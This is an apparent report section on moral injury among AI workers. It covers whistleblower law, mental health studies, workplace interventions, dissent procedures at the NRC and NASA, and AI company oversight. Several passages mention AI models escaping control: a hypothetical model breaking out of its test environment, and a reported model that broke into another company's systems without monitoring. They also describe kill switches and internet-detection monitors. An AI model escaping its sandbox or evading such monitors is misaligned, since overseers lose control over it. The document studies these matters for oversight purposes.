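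In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to drop agreements that ban criticism about risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.

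Senator Chuck Grassley also wrote to OpenAI's chief executive that year about the company's agreements, according to his office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Ordinary confidentiality agreements remain, and companies have legitimate reasons for them. A rival would pay well for the details of a training method, and the users whose conversations Ana reads have a right to privacy. But a safety warning often depends on the same confidential facts. Companies generally don't publish their exit terms, so outsiders can't tell how many former employees still have to keep quiet about risks.

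Employees who speak up inside the company may also doubt that it will treat them fairly. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said her dismissal had nothing to do with those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation. This one may not have been, but coworkers who can't tell may keep quiet to be safe.

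### Secrecy and support for contractors

A confidentiality agreement can harm a worker who never meant to disclose anything. Suppose Ana works for an outsourcing company and has signed a promise not to discuss her work with anyone. She wants to see a therapist, but the agreement doesn't mention therapists and she can't afford a lawyer to explain it. Her employer offers a free counsellor, but she doubts that what she says will stay confidential, as did some of the moderators Spence and DeMarco surveyed. So she doesn't tell anyone, including her husband.

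A confidentiality agreement can lead a worker to hide her distress, which sustains shame. Many such agreements probably wouldn't stop her from describing her own distress to a doctor, but if she believes hers does, she is just as isolated as if it did. Contractors are more exposed to this than permanent staff because a client can end the contract without dismissing anyone. No one seems to have measured how many workers avoid treatment because of a confidentiality agreement.

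### American law

Suppose Owen discovers that his company's newest model can break out of its test environment. His manager does nothing, and he wants to tell the government. Whether the law protects him depends on where he works, what his job is and how much harm the model could do.

The United States has no general law protecting whistleblowers in private companies. Its Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings about a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only from government employees. Other federal laws cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. In California, where several of the leading AI companies have their headquarters, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects employees who report a violation of any law, either to the government or inside the company. The section's most important gap, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*,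 is that it doesn't protect warnings about a serious danger that breaks no law. New York's law, unlike those of most states, also covers dangers to public health or safety, and it protects some independent contractors.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills the gap for companies that train the largest models. It protects employees who report a reasonable belief that their company's work poses a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", which the statute defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Employees can also report breaches of SB 53 itself. They may go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to investigate, but the law gives them no right to tell a journalist. The biggest companies must also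 run an anonymous internal channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation, one of the few legal provisions that addresses the concern that reporting is futile as well as the fear of retaliation.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed this group and weakened the safeguards. Owen qualifies if he can connect the model's escape to harm that meets the law's threshold. A pretraining researcher with the same information probably doesn't, and neither does a contractor. Violence by Ana's threatening users would fall far below the threshold, as did the attack at Tumbler Ridge, which killed eight people besides the attacker.

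"Illusion" seems slightly too strong, because the two Californian laws work together. SB 53 requires the biggest companies to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company that breaks its own framework therefore breaks the law, and any of its employees in California can report that under section 1102.5. But this doesn't help an employee who thinks the framework is too weak.

The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go much further. It would protect current and former employees who warn of a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Employees who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back, with back pay and damages, according to Capitol Releases. Owen would very likely qualify for protection. A reviewer who had failed to persuade her company to report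 a violent user could at least argue that she qualified too, though a court might decide that the danger came from the user rather than from AI.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. According to Sayidali and colleagues, this version covers contractors as well as employees, and both versions bar agreements that force disputes into private arbitration. Congress had passed neither version when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes another proposal, which would override state AI laws for three years. It could suspend SB 53's protections, depending on its final wording.

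### European law

European law covers far more people. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act. It protects employees, former employees, job applicants, the self-employed, volunteers, and people who work for contractors and suppliers. They need reasonable grounds to believe their report is true. They can go straight to an authority, and in some cases to the public, for example when the danger is imminent or an authority has failed to act. An employer that then punishes them has to prove it had another reason. That would help in cases like those where an American employee struggles to prove retaliation.

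The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most general AI models, opened an encrypted reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it to report anonymously in any official EU language and to receive follow-up questions.

The directive still protects only reports of breaches, not of dangers that are legal. The AI Act narrows this gap by requiring companies with the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so much conduct that is lawful but reckless in the United States could be a breach in Europe. But the Act generally exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, which is when Owen is likely to find a problem. An engineer in San Francisco can send a message to the AI Office, but a European court is unlikely to get her job back if her American employer fires her. A labeller in Nairobi would have the same problem.

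Even the best of these laws helps mainly after an employer has done something provable, such as firing someone. If Owen's colleagues just stop inviting him to meetings, he may have no case to take to court.

### Whistleblowers' mental health

Whistleblowers who take their concerns outside their organisations often end up in poor mental health. *Mental Health Problems Among Whistleblowers* (van der Velden, Pecoraro and colleagues, 2018) compared 27 Dutch whistleblowers with several other groups. Very severe general mental health problems affected 44.4% of the whistleblowers, compared with 7.4% of people of the same sex, age group, education and family situation. The figure was 23.8% among cancer patients and 34.0% among people with disabilities that limited their work. After the researchers adjusted for background, whistleblowers still did clearly worse than people with disabilities, but the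 difference from cancer patients could have been due to chance.

They also report that about 85% of the whistleblowers had severe symptoms of at least one of five problems, such as depression or poor sleep. This figure makes the whistleblowers seem more unusual than they were, because "severe" meant scoring in the top fifth of the Dutch population. If the five scales were unrelated, 67% of the public would score that high on at least one. The real share must be lower, because people with one problem tend to have others, but still well above 20%. The figures for single scales are more informative. 53.8% of whistleblowers scored in the top fifth on depression, and 50.0% did on interpersonal sensitivity and distrust.

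The 27 people in the sample were all in contact with two organisations that help whistleblowers, so they may have had more trouble than most. All of them had eventually gone outside their own organisations, so the results are weak evidence about people who tell a manager and get the problem fixed. About four in five reported very negative effects on their work and on their income. People who had blown the whistle before 2012 were in no better health than those who had done so later, which suggests that the problems last, though a sample this small could miss even a fairly large improvement.

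### Does disclosure relieve moral injury?

van der Velden and colleagues compared whistleblowers with people who, as far as anyone knows, had nothing to disclose. To find out whether speaking up relieves moral injury, we would need to compare them with people who saw similar wrongdoing and kept quiet. A survey of 95 nurses in Western Australia did include 25 silent ones. The nurses who reported misconduct suffered severe professional reprisals, while those who stayed silent suffered few professional consequences. But the survey was about stress and coping, not moral injury, and only 20% of the nurses who received it replied.

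Disclosure might reduce one kind of moral injury and increase the other. If Ana tells the police about a user, her shame at having known and done nothing should ease. If the company then calls her unstable and colleagues stop speaking to her, she has a new reason to distrust people. Roger Boisjoly believed he had done all he could to stop the Challenger launch, but his colleagues shunned him for testifying about it.

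Several writers on whistleblowing blame retaliation for most of the harm. According to *Diagnosing Retaliation* in Whistleblower Network News, Jackie Garrick, founder of Whistleblowers of America, interviewed 72 former whistleblowers and concluded that retaliation causes workplace traumatic stress that leads to moral injury. *Institutional Betrayal and Gaslighting* (2018) argues that nurses who report misconduct are hurt mainly by the emotional manipulation employers use to discredit them, a form of institutional betrayal. Both explanations are plausible, but the original wrongdoing could also have injured these people before anybody retaliated, and it is hard to separate that injury from the harm of retaliation through interviews after the event.

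A person with less shame but more distrust could still be better off, if shame disrupts daily life more than distrust does, as McNally's results for animal care workers suggest. The Dutch whistleblowers are a reason for caution, since many had lost income and relationships as well as trust, and any of these losses can make a person depressed.

Retaliation also does more harm to people who can't easily find other work. A well-known AI researcher who speaks out may have other offers within weeks. If Meta blacklisted the Nairobi moderators, as they allege, they had far less chance of finding another job, and those on work permits could also lose the right to stay in Kenya.

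## Limiting exposure and treating injured workers

Employers can act before workers see harmful material, while they are working with it, or after it has hurt them. Nobody appears to have run a controlled test of any of these interventions on red-teamers, so they remain proposals for that group. Existing tests mostly involve content moderators, or members of the public doing a moderator's job for half an hour. These tests measure shock and stress, and provide very little evidence about shame or lost trust.

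### Before exposure

One content worker told Zhang and colleagues that she had expected a really easy job. Many others wanted better warning of what they would see and how it might affect them. The researchers used such complaints to develop AURA, a set of eight recommendations for employers. The first recommendations, on recruitment, are that job advertisements should describe the material and that new staff could look at AI-generated examples of each kind. In a later workshop, one worker said their team was then hiring with an "absurdly vague" job description. The researchers used the workshops to test whether the advice made sense to content workers, but did not try it in any organisation.

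A warning only helps people who can afford to turn the job down, and few of them can predict how they will feel after six months. If staff could refuse a category of material at any time without losing pay, Maya, the red-teamer, could stop testing for child abuse once she found she couldn't bear it. The drawback is that a subject everyone refuses might go untested. But if people can refuse openly, the company can at least see the gap and hire for it, which it can't do if Maya has to hide her reluctance.

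Employers can also prepare staff for morally difficult events. In their review *Moral injury prevention and intervention*, Williamson, Kothari and colleagues (2025) list feeling unprepared as a risk factor for moral injury and recommend that managers talk frankly about the events staff may face. Croak and colleagues give an example from resuscitation training, where the mannequin often survives although many real patients die. A student who thinks good technique always saves the patient will blame herself when it doesn't. Similarly, a company could tell Ana, the chatbot reviewer, that even careful reviewers miss some real threats, and roughly how many.

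The evidence for training is poor, though it seems sensible and costs almost nothing. Williamson and colleagues cite a study in which health workers learned ethical theory and discussed dilemmas from their own work. Their moral distress fell no more than that of staff who had no training.

### Hours, rotation and prepared prompts

The evidence for limiting hours is correlational. Zhang and colleagues found worse sleep among people who worked longer without a break, and Spence and DeMarco found a jump in distress among moderators who saw disturbing content every day. If that jump is real, whole days away from such material might help more than shorter daily sessions. Employers also have to lower quotas when they limit hours, or people will just work faster. One of Zhang and colleagues' workshop participants said she would probably skip even a useful career event because it would take time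 from her assigned production hours.

*When Testing AI Tests Us* takes the idea of rotation from social work, where researchers have advised managers to give each person a varied caseload. Red-teamers with the right skills could alternate between red-teaming and ordinary security testing. Rotation spreads exposure among more people but doesn't reduce the total. Five reviewers who each spend one day a week on child abuse reports see as much between them as one who reviews them full time. Rotation makes sense if the harm comes mainly from daily exposure, but its benefit is much less clear if every hour does the same damage.

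Red-teamers can also work from a prepared list of prompts, which spares them from inventing the attacks. Because the list contains only attacks that somebody has already thought of, it suits routine checks for known faults in a new model but is a poor way to find other faults.

### Blurring and greyscale

Facebook lets its moderators blur images or turn them grey, which makes wounds look less vivid. In one earlier study, moderators spent two weeks with normal images and then two weeks with altered ones. Greyscale improved their positive mood, blurring made it worse, and neither changed their negative mood. But the moderators knew the changes were supposed to help, so their expectations may have affected the results.

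*Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) reports two better-controlled experiments with Americans recruited online. In the first, 309 people judged whether 32 images broke rules modelled on Facebook's. Most of the images showed disturbing subjects, such as dead bodies, torture and animal abuse. The researchers randomly assigned people to see the images unaltered, blurred or in greyscale. Afterwards everyone read dull science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came to mind uninvited.

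Neither alteration helped. Mood worsened and anxiety rose by about the same amount in all three groups. People who saw blurred images had 1.42 times as many intrusive memories as those who saw the originals, though that difference could be due to chance.

In the second experiment, 365 people chose their own format, as Facebook's moderators can. Seventy per cent kept the originals, most often because they wanted to judge accurately. Those who chose blur or greyscale had about nine intrusive memories in five minutes, the same as everyone else. They also found those memories more distressing, perhaps because sensitive people are more likely to want a filter. Two-thirds of the greyscale users said it had softened the images, so a company that evaluates its filters by asking staff whether they like them could easily be misled.

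The alterations did not seem to reduce accuracy, though I wouldn't rely on this finding. In both experiments, people in every group spotted an average of 13.4 to 13.7 of the 14 clearest violations.

The researchers chose images that people could recognise in any format, and they excluded anyone who missed more than three of the 14. The measure also left out the ten disturbing images that people disagreed about, which are the kind real reviewers have to judge in seconds.

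Only about 6% of the participants had moderation experience, and they saw still images for one short session, so the results may not hold for professionals. Participants also couldn't adjust the filters. In an earlier study, people who could adjust the blur on each image with a slider felt better than people with no blur, which suggests that control matters more than the filter. Filters also don't address moral conflict. If Ana has to leave up a video of a man beating a boy, the boy is in the same danger whether or not she sees it in grey.

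### De-roling and debriefing

Actors who play disturbing characters have routines for getting out of character, and *When Testing AI Tests Us* proposes that red-teamers copy two of them. In de-roling, a performer does something to reinforce her identity apart from the character. In debriefing, she talks with others about how playing the character felt. Maya could imagine the violent ex-husband she imitates as a separate person sitting beside her. She could write his messages under a different username, on a dedicated computer profile, and log out when she finishes. Once a week, she and her colleagues could discuss how it felt when an attack worked, as well as how they did it.

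Unlike blurring and shorter hours, this addresses the worry that skill at the job reveals a bad character. If Maya hears that her colleagues also felt sick when their best attack succeeded, she has less reason to think something is wrong with her. But the paper offers no trial of either routine, even in actors, and calls for randomised trials in red-teamers. Williamson and colleagues also cite a review in which generic debriefing after traumatic incidents at work was associated with worse outcomes. A regular conversation among colleagues is quite different from a compulsory session after a disaster, but the finding is a good reason to test debriefing before requiring it.

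The paper also suggests showing red-teamers pleasant things that people have made with AI. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of a similar measure. Moderators saw cute or awe-inspiring images during breaks, and the experienced ones reported more stress afterwards.

A more promising suggestion is to tell red-teamers which safety features resulted from their work. This gives them evidence that the unpleasant work protected someone. It only works if the company fixes the faults they find. If the company falsely claims to have fixed them, red-teamers have a new reason to feel betrayed.

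### Why workers don't use the support on offer

In Zhang and colleagues' survey, 28% of respondents didn't use the professional support available to them, and red-teamers were less likely to use it than other respondents. Some people don't need this support, and others find it poorly suited to them. One worker called therapy sessions at work a waste because the rules barred any discussion of problems outside work.

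*When Testing AI Tests Us* draws on research on moderators to list further reasons for not using counselling. Some feared that the counsellor would report them to their employer, some didn't want to go over the material again, and some worried about traumatising the counsellor. Cost is also a barrier, especially for contractors. One moderator with inadequate health insurance asked colleagues with permanent jobs to help pay for a psychiatric appointment. Red-teamers who work on short projects may have no employer to provide a counsellor.

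Guilt is another obstacle to treatment. Croak and colleagues note that people may not want to tell a therapist about something they did if it could have legal consequences, and that clinicians can be unsure how far confidentiality extends. A reviewer could reasonably hesitate to discuss a decision that is now the subject of a lawsuit.

Workers may find it easier to talk to colleagues than to counsellors. In Spence and DeMarco's first survey, talking to colleagues was associated with lower distress among moderators, but using mental health services was not. People in the worst state have most reason to seek counselling, so this doesn't show that it fails. *When Testing AI Tests Us* proposes paying current and former red-teamers to support their peers, and keeping counsellors clearly separate from the employer. British hospitals already use a formal peer-support system called trauma risk management,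 in which trained colleagues monitor staff after a traumatic event and refer them for treatment if they don't recover. Croak and colleagues warn that the system depends on having treatment services to refer staff to.

### The TaskUs resilience programme

The outsourcing company TaskUs gets round some of these obstacles by paying moderators to attend its resilience programme during their shifts. Attendance is 80% to 90%. In regular sessions, coaches and mental health professionals use exercises, games and role play to teach skills such as calming the nervous system.

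Savio and colleagues surveyed 311 of the company's moderators, nearly all in Asia, over 18 months. They compared each person's answers from the first three months in the job with later ones. Only 131 people completed the last survey. They had been in the job for about two months at the first survey and nearly 14 at the last, so the study followed a typical participant for about 11 months.

Among the 131, secondary traumatic stress barely changed, from 20.2 to 21.2 on a scale of 10 to 50, where scores up to 22 count as low. Burnout rose slightly, from 16.9 to 18.0. Satisfaction from helping people fell a little, and so did resilience, which the programme was meant to build.

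Savio and colleagues conclude that the programme may have kept people stable, but they had no control group. Instead, they used earlier studies of moderators and other front-line workers, who had different jobs and employers, for comparison. TaskUs also screens applicants with a psychological test meant partly to identify those whom the work might harm, so its moderators should do better than most even without the programme.

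Drop-out also makes the results look better. We can calculate from the published averages that the 180 people missing from the final survey had an average burnout score of about 19.4 on the second, compared with 17.7 for those who remained. Nobody knows how many of them had left the company, joined too late to reach the final survey, or not replied.

TaskUs provides the programme, and its own ethics board exempted the study from full review, although an outside researcher chairs that board. All six authors work for the company. They argue that a control group would have been unethical because it would have denied protection to people at risk. This assumes that the programme protects people, which a trial would test. A company that can't train every site at once could start with randomly chosen sites and compare them with those still waiting.

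### Treatments for moral injury

In exposure therapy, a patient with PTSD repeatedly describes the frightening memory and returns to safe places she has been avoiding, until she learns that neither will hurt her. This suits someone who was attacked outside her home and now can't walk down her own street. It makes less sense for Ana if she marked a real threat as fiction and a woman was attacked, because she thinks the memory shows what kind of person she is, rather than being afraid of it. She may also be partly right that she was careless. Williamson and colleagues report concerns that exposure therapy can make guilt and shame worse, and that therapies which correct mistaken beliefs don't suit people whose self-blame is accurate.

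Brett Litz and his colleagues developed adaptive disclosure for such cases. The patient relives the event in imagination, as in exposure therapy, but then holds an imaginary conversation about it with a forgiving moral authority. Ana might choose an old teacher, confess to him what she did, and say aloud what she thinks he would answer. Confessing counters the secrecy that prolongs shame. She and the therapist then discuss what the event has to mean for the rest of her life.

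Trauma-informed guilt reduction therapy takes six or seven sessions and relies more on argument. The therapist helps the patient judge her part in the event accurately, including what she knew at the time and what she could have done. Ana might conclude that she was responsible for rushing, but not for the quota or the attack. She and the therapist then ask which of her values the guilt reflects and how she could act on them, perhaps by training new reviewers.

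The trials are encouraging but don't show that moral injury needs its own therapy. In a trial with Marines and sailors, adaptive disclosure worked about as well as cognitive processing therapy, a standard PTSD treatment that teaches patients to question beliefs such as "I am unforgivable". A longer version that added compassion meditation reduced veterans' PTSD, anger and difficulty functioning, but not their alcohol misuse. The review *Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* links both cognitive processing therapy and exposure therapy to reductions in guilt and shame, which weakens the case against the standard treatments.

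*A clinical trial comparing trauma-informed guilt reduction therapy (TrIGR)* (2022) tested the therapy against supportive sessions in which veterans chose what to talk about. Williamson and colleagues report that PTSD, depression and shame fell in the TrIGR group, but quality of life did not improve. *Changes in guilt cognitions mediate the effect of trauma informed guilt reduction* (2024) analysed data on 145 veterans from the trial and found that TrIGR helped by changing their beliefs about guilt, as it is meant to. Sonya Norman, who led the trial, helped develop the therapy and has published its manual, according to an editor's note to her *Treating Guilt and Shame Resulting from Trauma and Moral Injury*. Another trial, UC San Diego's *Non-Inferiority Trial of TrIGR for PTSD*, is designed to test whether TrIGR works as well as longer standard treatments.

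Nearly all this research involves American veterans, most of them men. One exception is a trial of a six-hour self-forgiveness workbook for university students who had wronged somebody. The students condemned themselves less afterwards, and those who thought they had done the most serious wrong improved the most. Nobody appears to have tested any of these treatments on AI workers. The treatments are also less useful for a worker whose injury is about betrayal, because she can't reason her way out of distrusting a manager who really did lie to her.

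### Does care let the employer off the hook?

The main objection to much of this is that it tries to change the worker without changing the work. If Ana is distressed because a rule forbids her to report dangerous users, breathing exercises will not change the rule. Resilience training may even make things worse for her, because if she breaks down after a year of it, her manager can conclude that she wasn't resilient enough. The training may also target the wrong thing, since resilience didn't protect health workers from moral injury in the follow-up studies that Croak and colleagues reviewed.

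*When Testing AI Tests Us* replies that workers are in distress now and need help while they wait for slower reforms such as secure employment. A stronger version of this reply is that even a perfect rule introduced tomorrow would not undo what Ana missed last year, and that somebody has to look at the reports of child abuse under any rule.

That is a convincing argument for treatment but a weak one for resilience training, which is mostly for people who are not yet injured. Employers can often change these people's jobs instead, by cutting quotas or giving them more say over difficult cases. The suspicion is justified when a company offers the training but makes neither change.

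Treatment may not work without such changes either. Williamson and colleagues point out that therapy has uncertain effects on people who are still exposed to whatever hurt them, since they may need to suppress their feelings to get through the day. If Ana spends an hour in therapy learning to judge her mistake fairly, then returns to the same queue and quota, she could make the same mistake the next day. Her employer should pay for the therapist and for the months she spends on other work.

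## Decision rights, dissent procedures and outside review

An employer can change how it makes the decisions that trouble its workers, whereas therapy and shorter shifts leave those decisions as they are. If Owen, the safety tester, thinks a model is unsafe and his company wants to release it anyway, it matters who decides, whether that person has to answer his argument, and whether he can take it to anyone else. Organisations usually adopt rules on these points to avoid disasters rather than to protect anyone's conscience, and nobody appears to have measured how the rules affect moral injury.

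### Changing how a company decides

A company could require any manager who overrules a safety judgement to write down which facts she accepts, why she finds the risk tolerable and what would change her mind. This mainly addresses the employee's sense of betrayal, because the employee no longer has to guess at the manager's motive. But managers who know that a court may read their reasons will be tempted to let lawyers write them. An employee who later learns that the written reason was false will probably feel more betrayed than if she had been given no reason.

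A record of the employee's own objection helps more with guilt about failing to prevent harm. Ana, the chatbot reviewer, could look up what she wrote about a threatening user instead of wondering for years whether she was clear enough. She might also find that she was less certain than she remembers. The record does little good if nobody with power reads it.

Letting employees appeal to someone outside the product line could relieve moral distress, because that person may be able to remove whatever is stopping them from doing what they think is right. It also makes betrayal less likely, since the final decision is no longer made by someone whose bonus depends on the launch. However, a suitable reviewer may be hard to find, because people far from a product may not understand it and those who do often want it to succeed.

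A worker who can stop a launch herself has little cause for moral distress, but if she hesitates and somebody gets hurt, she is responsible. In McNally's study, people who blamed themselves had the highest rates of moral injury, so a company that gives workers this authority could replace the risk that they feel betrayed with a greater risk that they feel ashamed. It could reduce this danger by giving the authority to several people and not punishing false alarms. If false alarms are punished, people may never dare to halt work.

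A separate reporting line guards against Owen softening a finding because the person who sets his pay wants to launch. It fails if his team hears about new products too late to test them properly, or if both lines lead to the same executive, who is impatient to launch.

### Differing professional opinions at the NRC

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, has had a formal dissent procedure for more than forty years. An employee who disagrees with a draft can refuse to concur, and her objection goes into the file along with the managers' answer. Once the agency has taken a position, she can submit a "differing professional opinion."

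An employee who disagrees with an agency decision first has to discuss the problem with her supervisor. If that doesn't settle it, she writes a statement describing the agency's position, her own view and what she thinks will happen if the agency doesn't change course. A programme manager checks that the statement qualifies. A senior manager then appoints a panel, usually three employees who did not work on the decision, and she can propose candidates for one of the seats. She and the panel agree on a summary of her concerns. The panel investigates them and sends its recommendations to the senior manager, who makes a decision and explains it to her in writing. She can appeal to the agency's top staff official and ask the agency to publish the file.

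The procedure does not automatically halt the disputed activity while the panel works. In 2013 Michael Peck, who had been the senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used it to argue that the plant had not been shown to withstand earthquakes on newly studied faults and should shut down until it had been. A panel reviewed his opinion, and the agency rejected it in 2014 with written reasons, then rejected his appeal. The plant kept running throughout.

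Joram Hopenfeld, an NRC engineer, had more success, though it took about a decade. From the early 1990s he argued that the agency was underestimating the danger of cracked steam generator tubes. In 2001 members of the NRC's independent advisory committee found merit in some of his technical points and recommended more research, but did not reject the repair rules he opposed.

In most years the staff of nearly 3,000 submit only a handful of differing opinions, perhaps because informal discussion settles most disputes, or perhaps because people are afraid. Surveys by the agency's inspector general have repeatedly found that a minority of staff don't feel safe disagreeing. In an internal study of reprisal published in 2018, some people who had used the dissent procedures believed that managers had punished them for it, for example with worse appraisals. These are perceptions, and people already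 on bad terms with their managers may be more likely to file a formal dissent, but fear keeps people from speaking up even when it is unjustified.

### NASA after Columbia

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam hit the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer, wanted images of the wing taken in orbit, but managers did not pursue them. He drafted an email calling this "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)" and showed it to a colleague but never sent it to the managers. Columbia broke up on its return, killing all seven people on board.

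The accident investigators found that the safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for funding. They recommended an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters, with no responsibility for schedule or cost. NASA eventually set up separate authorities for engineering, safety and health, whose staff report outside the programmes they check. When a safety risk remains, the relevant authority must agree that it is acceptable, the programme manager must accept it, and the people who will face it must consent.

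NASA also wrote rules for formal dissent. A team member can agree with a decision, disagree but support it, or disagree and ask for a higher-level review. A dissenter who asks for a review writes one document with the people they disagree with, covering the facts they all accept, each side's position and reasons, and their recommendations. They take it to the next level of management and, if necessary, up to NASA's administrator. In an emergency they can argue the case aloud and write it up later. The final decision and the reasons for it go to the dissenter and into the programme's records.

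Two shuttle missions show what open disagreement could achieve. Before a July 2006 launch, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, voted against flying because more foam might come loose. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them and publicly explained that the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Scolese and O'Connor accepted that this protected the crew and did not appeal. The shuttle returned safely. In early 2009, engineers disagreed about whether a broken valve could endanger the next flight, and NASA delayed the launch by about a month while the engineers ran tests.

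Both examples involve people with access to the agency's leaders, so they are weak evidence of how a junior engineer would have fared. A consulting firm's 2004 survey found that NASA staff still did not feel fully comfortable raising safety concerns with management. NASA has since ranked as the best large federal agency to work for in most years, but staff can be happy for many reasons besides the freedom to dissent.

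### Evidence from hospitals

The evidence linking supportive leaders to less moral injury among health workers is almost entirely correlational. According to Croak and colleagues, nurses reported less moral injury in organisations they rated as effective, a rating based partly on whether there were forums for raising concerns with leaders and policies for responding to a crisis. Staff who felt unsupported by managers and colleagues also had worse mental health. Causation could run the other way, because a nurse who has lost trust in people will probably rate her managers poorly. Croak and colleagues also suggest that frank conversations between staff and managers can repair trust after a betrayal, but most evaluations of such practices have been small.

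A good trial supports ethics consultation, in which a trained adviser helps staff and families with a difficult case. In 2003 Lawrence Schneiderman and colleagues reported on 551 intensive care patients in seven American hospitals who were randomly assigned to an ethics consultation or ordinary care. Among patients who died in hospital, those whose cases had a consultation spent fewer days there and less time on life support. Death rates did not differ, and 87% of the doctors, nurses and family members found the consultation helpful. The trial did not measure moral distress, but nurses often name futile life support as a cause of it, so a consultation may spare them some distress.

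The best experiment on fair treatment is about pay. In 2006 the psychologist Jerald Greenberg published a study of 467 nurses at four hospitals, two of which had changed their pay systems and cut nurses' pay. Nurses who lost pay slept worse, but they had less insomnia if their supervisors had learned to treat staff with respect and explain decisions, both straight after the training and six months later. With only four hospitals, something else about one of them could explain part of the result. Still, the study suggests that a respectful explanation can reduce distress for months, even when the decision stays the same. As with the studies of layoffs and pay, this may not hold when lives are at stake.

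### Internal procedures at AI companies

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lets staff and contractors escalate AI safety concerns to the compliance team, anonymously if they like. That team consults experts and checks whether "the right decision makers" made the decision with enough information. It can then close the matter or pass it to senior leaders, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

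This is a real route of appeal, but it gives employees less than the NRC does. When someone reports misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. It sets no such deadlines for safety concerns. It promises to say when the review has ended and to communicate outcomes "to the extent appropriate", but not to give written reasons. In the policy, OpenAI asks employees who dislike a decision to consider whether it was made with good intentions, sound reasoning and real debate. Those are sensible questions, but Owen couldn't answer them without seeing the reasoning.

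OpenAI asks contractors to raise concerns with their own employer first, unless the concern involves OpenAI employees or an emergency. If Ana worked for an outsourcing company, she would have to start with managers who might fear losing the contract.

AIWI, the whistleblower campaign group, called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive public commitment by a leading AI company. It noted that Anthropic had published a policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous models. A channel for reporting breaches does not help staff who think the rules are too weak.

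In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, OpenAI promises to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what could make that justification lapse. The framework covers only catastrophic risks, with a threshold similar to SB 53's, so a decision about one threatening user would not qualify. OpenAI also doesn't promise that this documentation will answer any particular employee's objection.

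Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its main rulebook for dangerous capabilities, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leaders have the final say, under the oversight of the board's safety committee. That committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website, all but two of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's own board. An employee who appeals to the committee is therefore going outside the product line, but to a body still closely tied to the company.

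OpenAI has also begun to shift the burden of proof to those who want to proceed. A safety case, as used in aviation and nuclear power, is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described full safety cases as an aspiration, but argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing their most advanced reinforcement learning runs. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a required review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release.

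Requiring a safety case addresses Roger Boisjoly's complaint that the engineers had to prove the Challenger launch unsafe. If Owen's company needs a convincing argument for safety before it can proceed, he only has to find a flaw in that argument. But the people who want to launch may also write the safety case, and a reviewer with forty pages to read by Friday may miss the flaw.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, or if the system itself fails. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a training job ends automatically if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet. Automatic limits like this are probably easier on staff than personal authority, because nobody has to win an argument or live with having hesitated. But they only cover dangers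 that someone foresaw. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI had no monitoring running on the model that broke into another company's systems, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

For everything else, the important thing is who may give the order, because a 35-second switch doesn't help a tester who needs three days to persuade a vice-president to use it.

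### Outside assessors

In October 2026 Anthropic gave a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access to its systems similar to what employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable for decisions that rest partly on information it can't publish. The six METR researchers have company laptops and office space, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

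METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. The company can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model design, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. But for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that redactions had been made.

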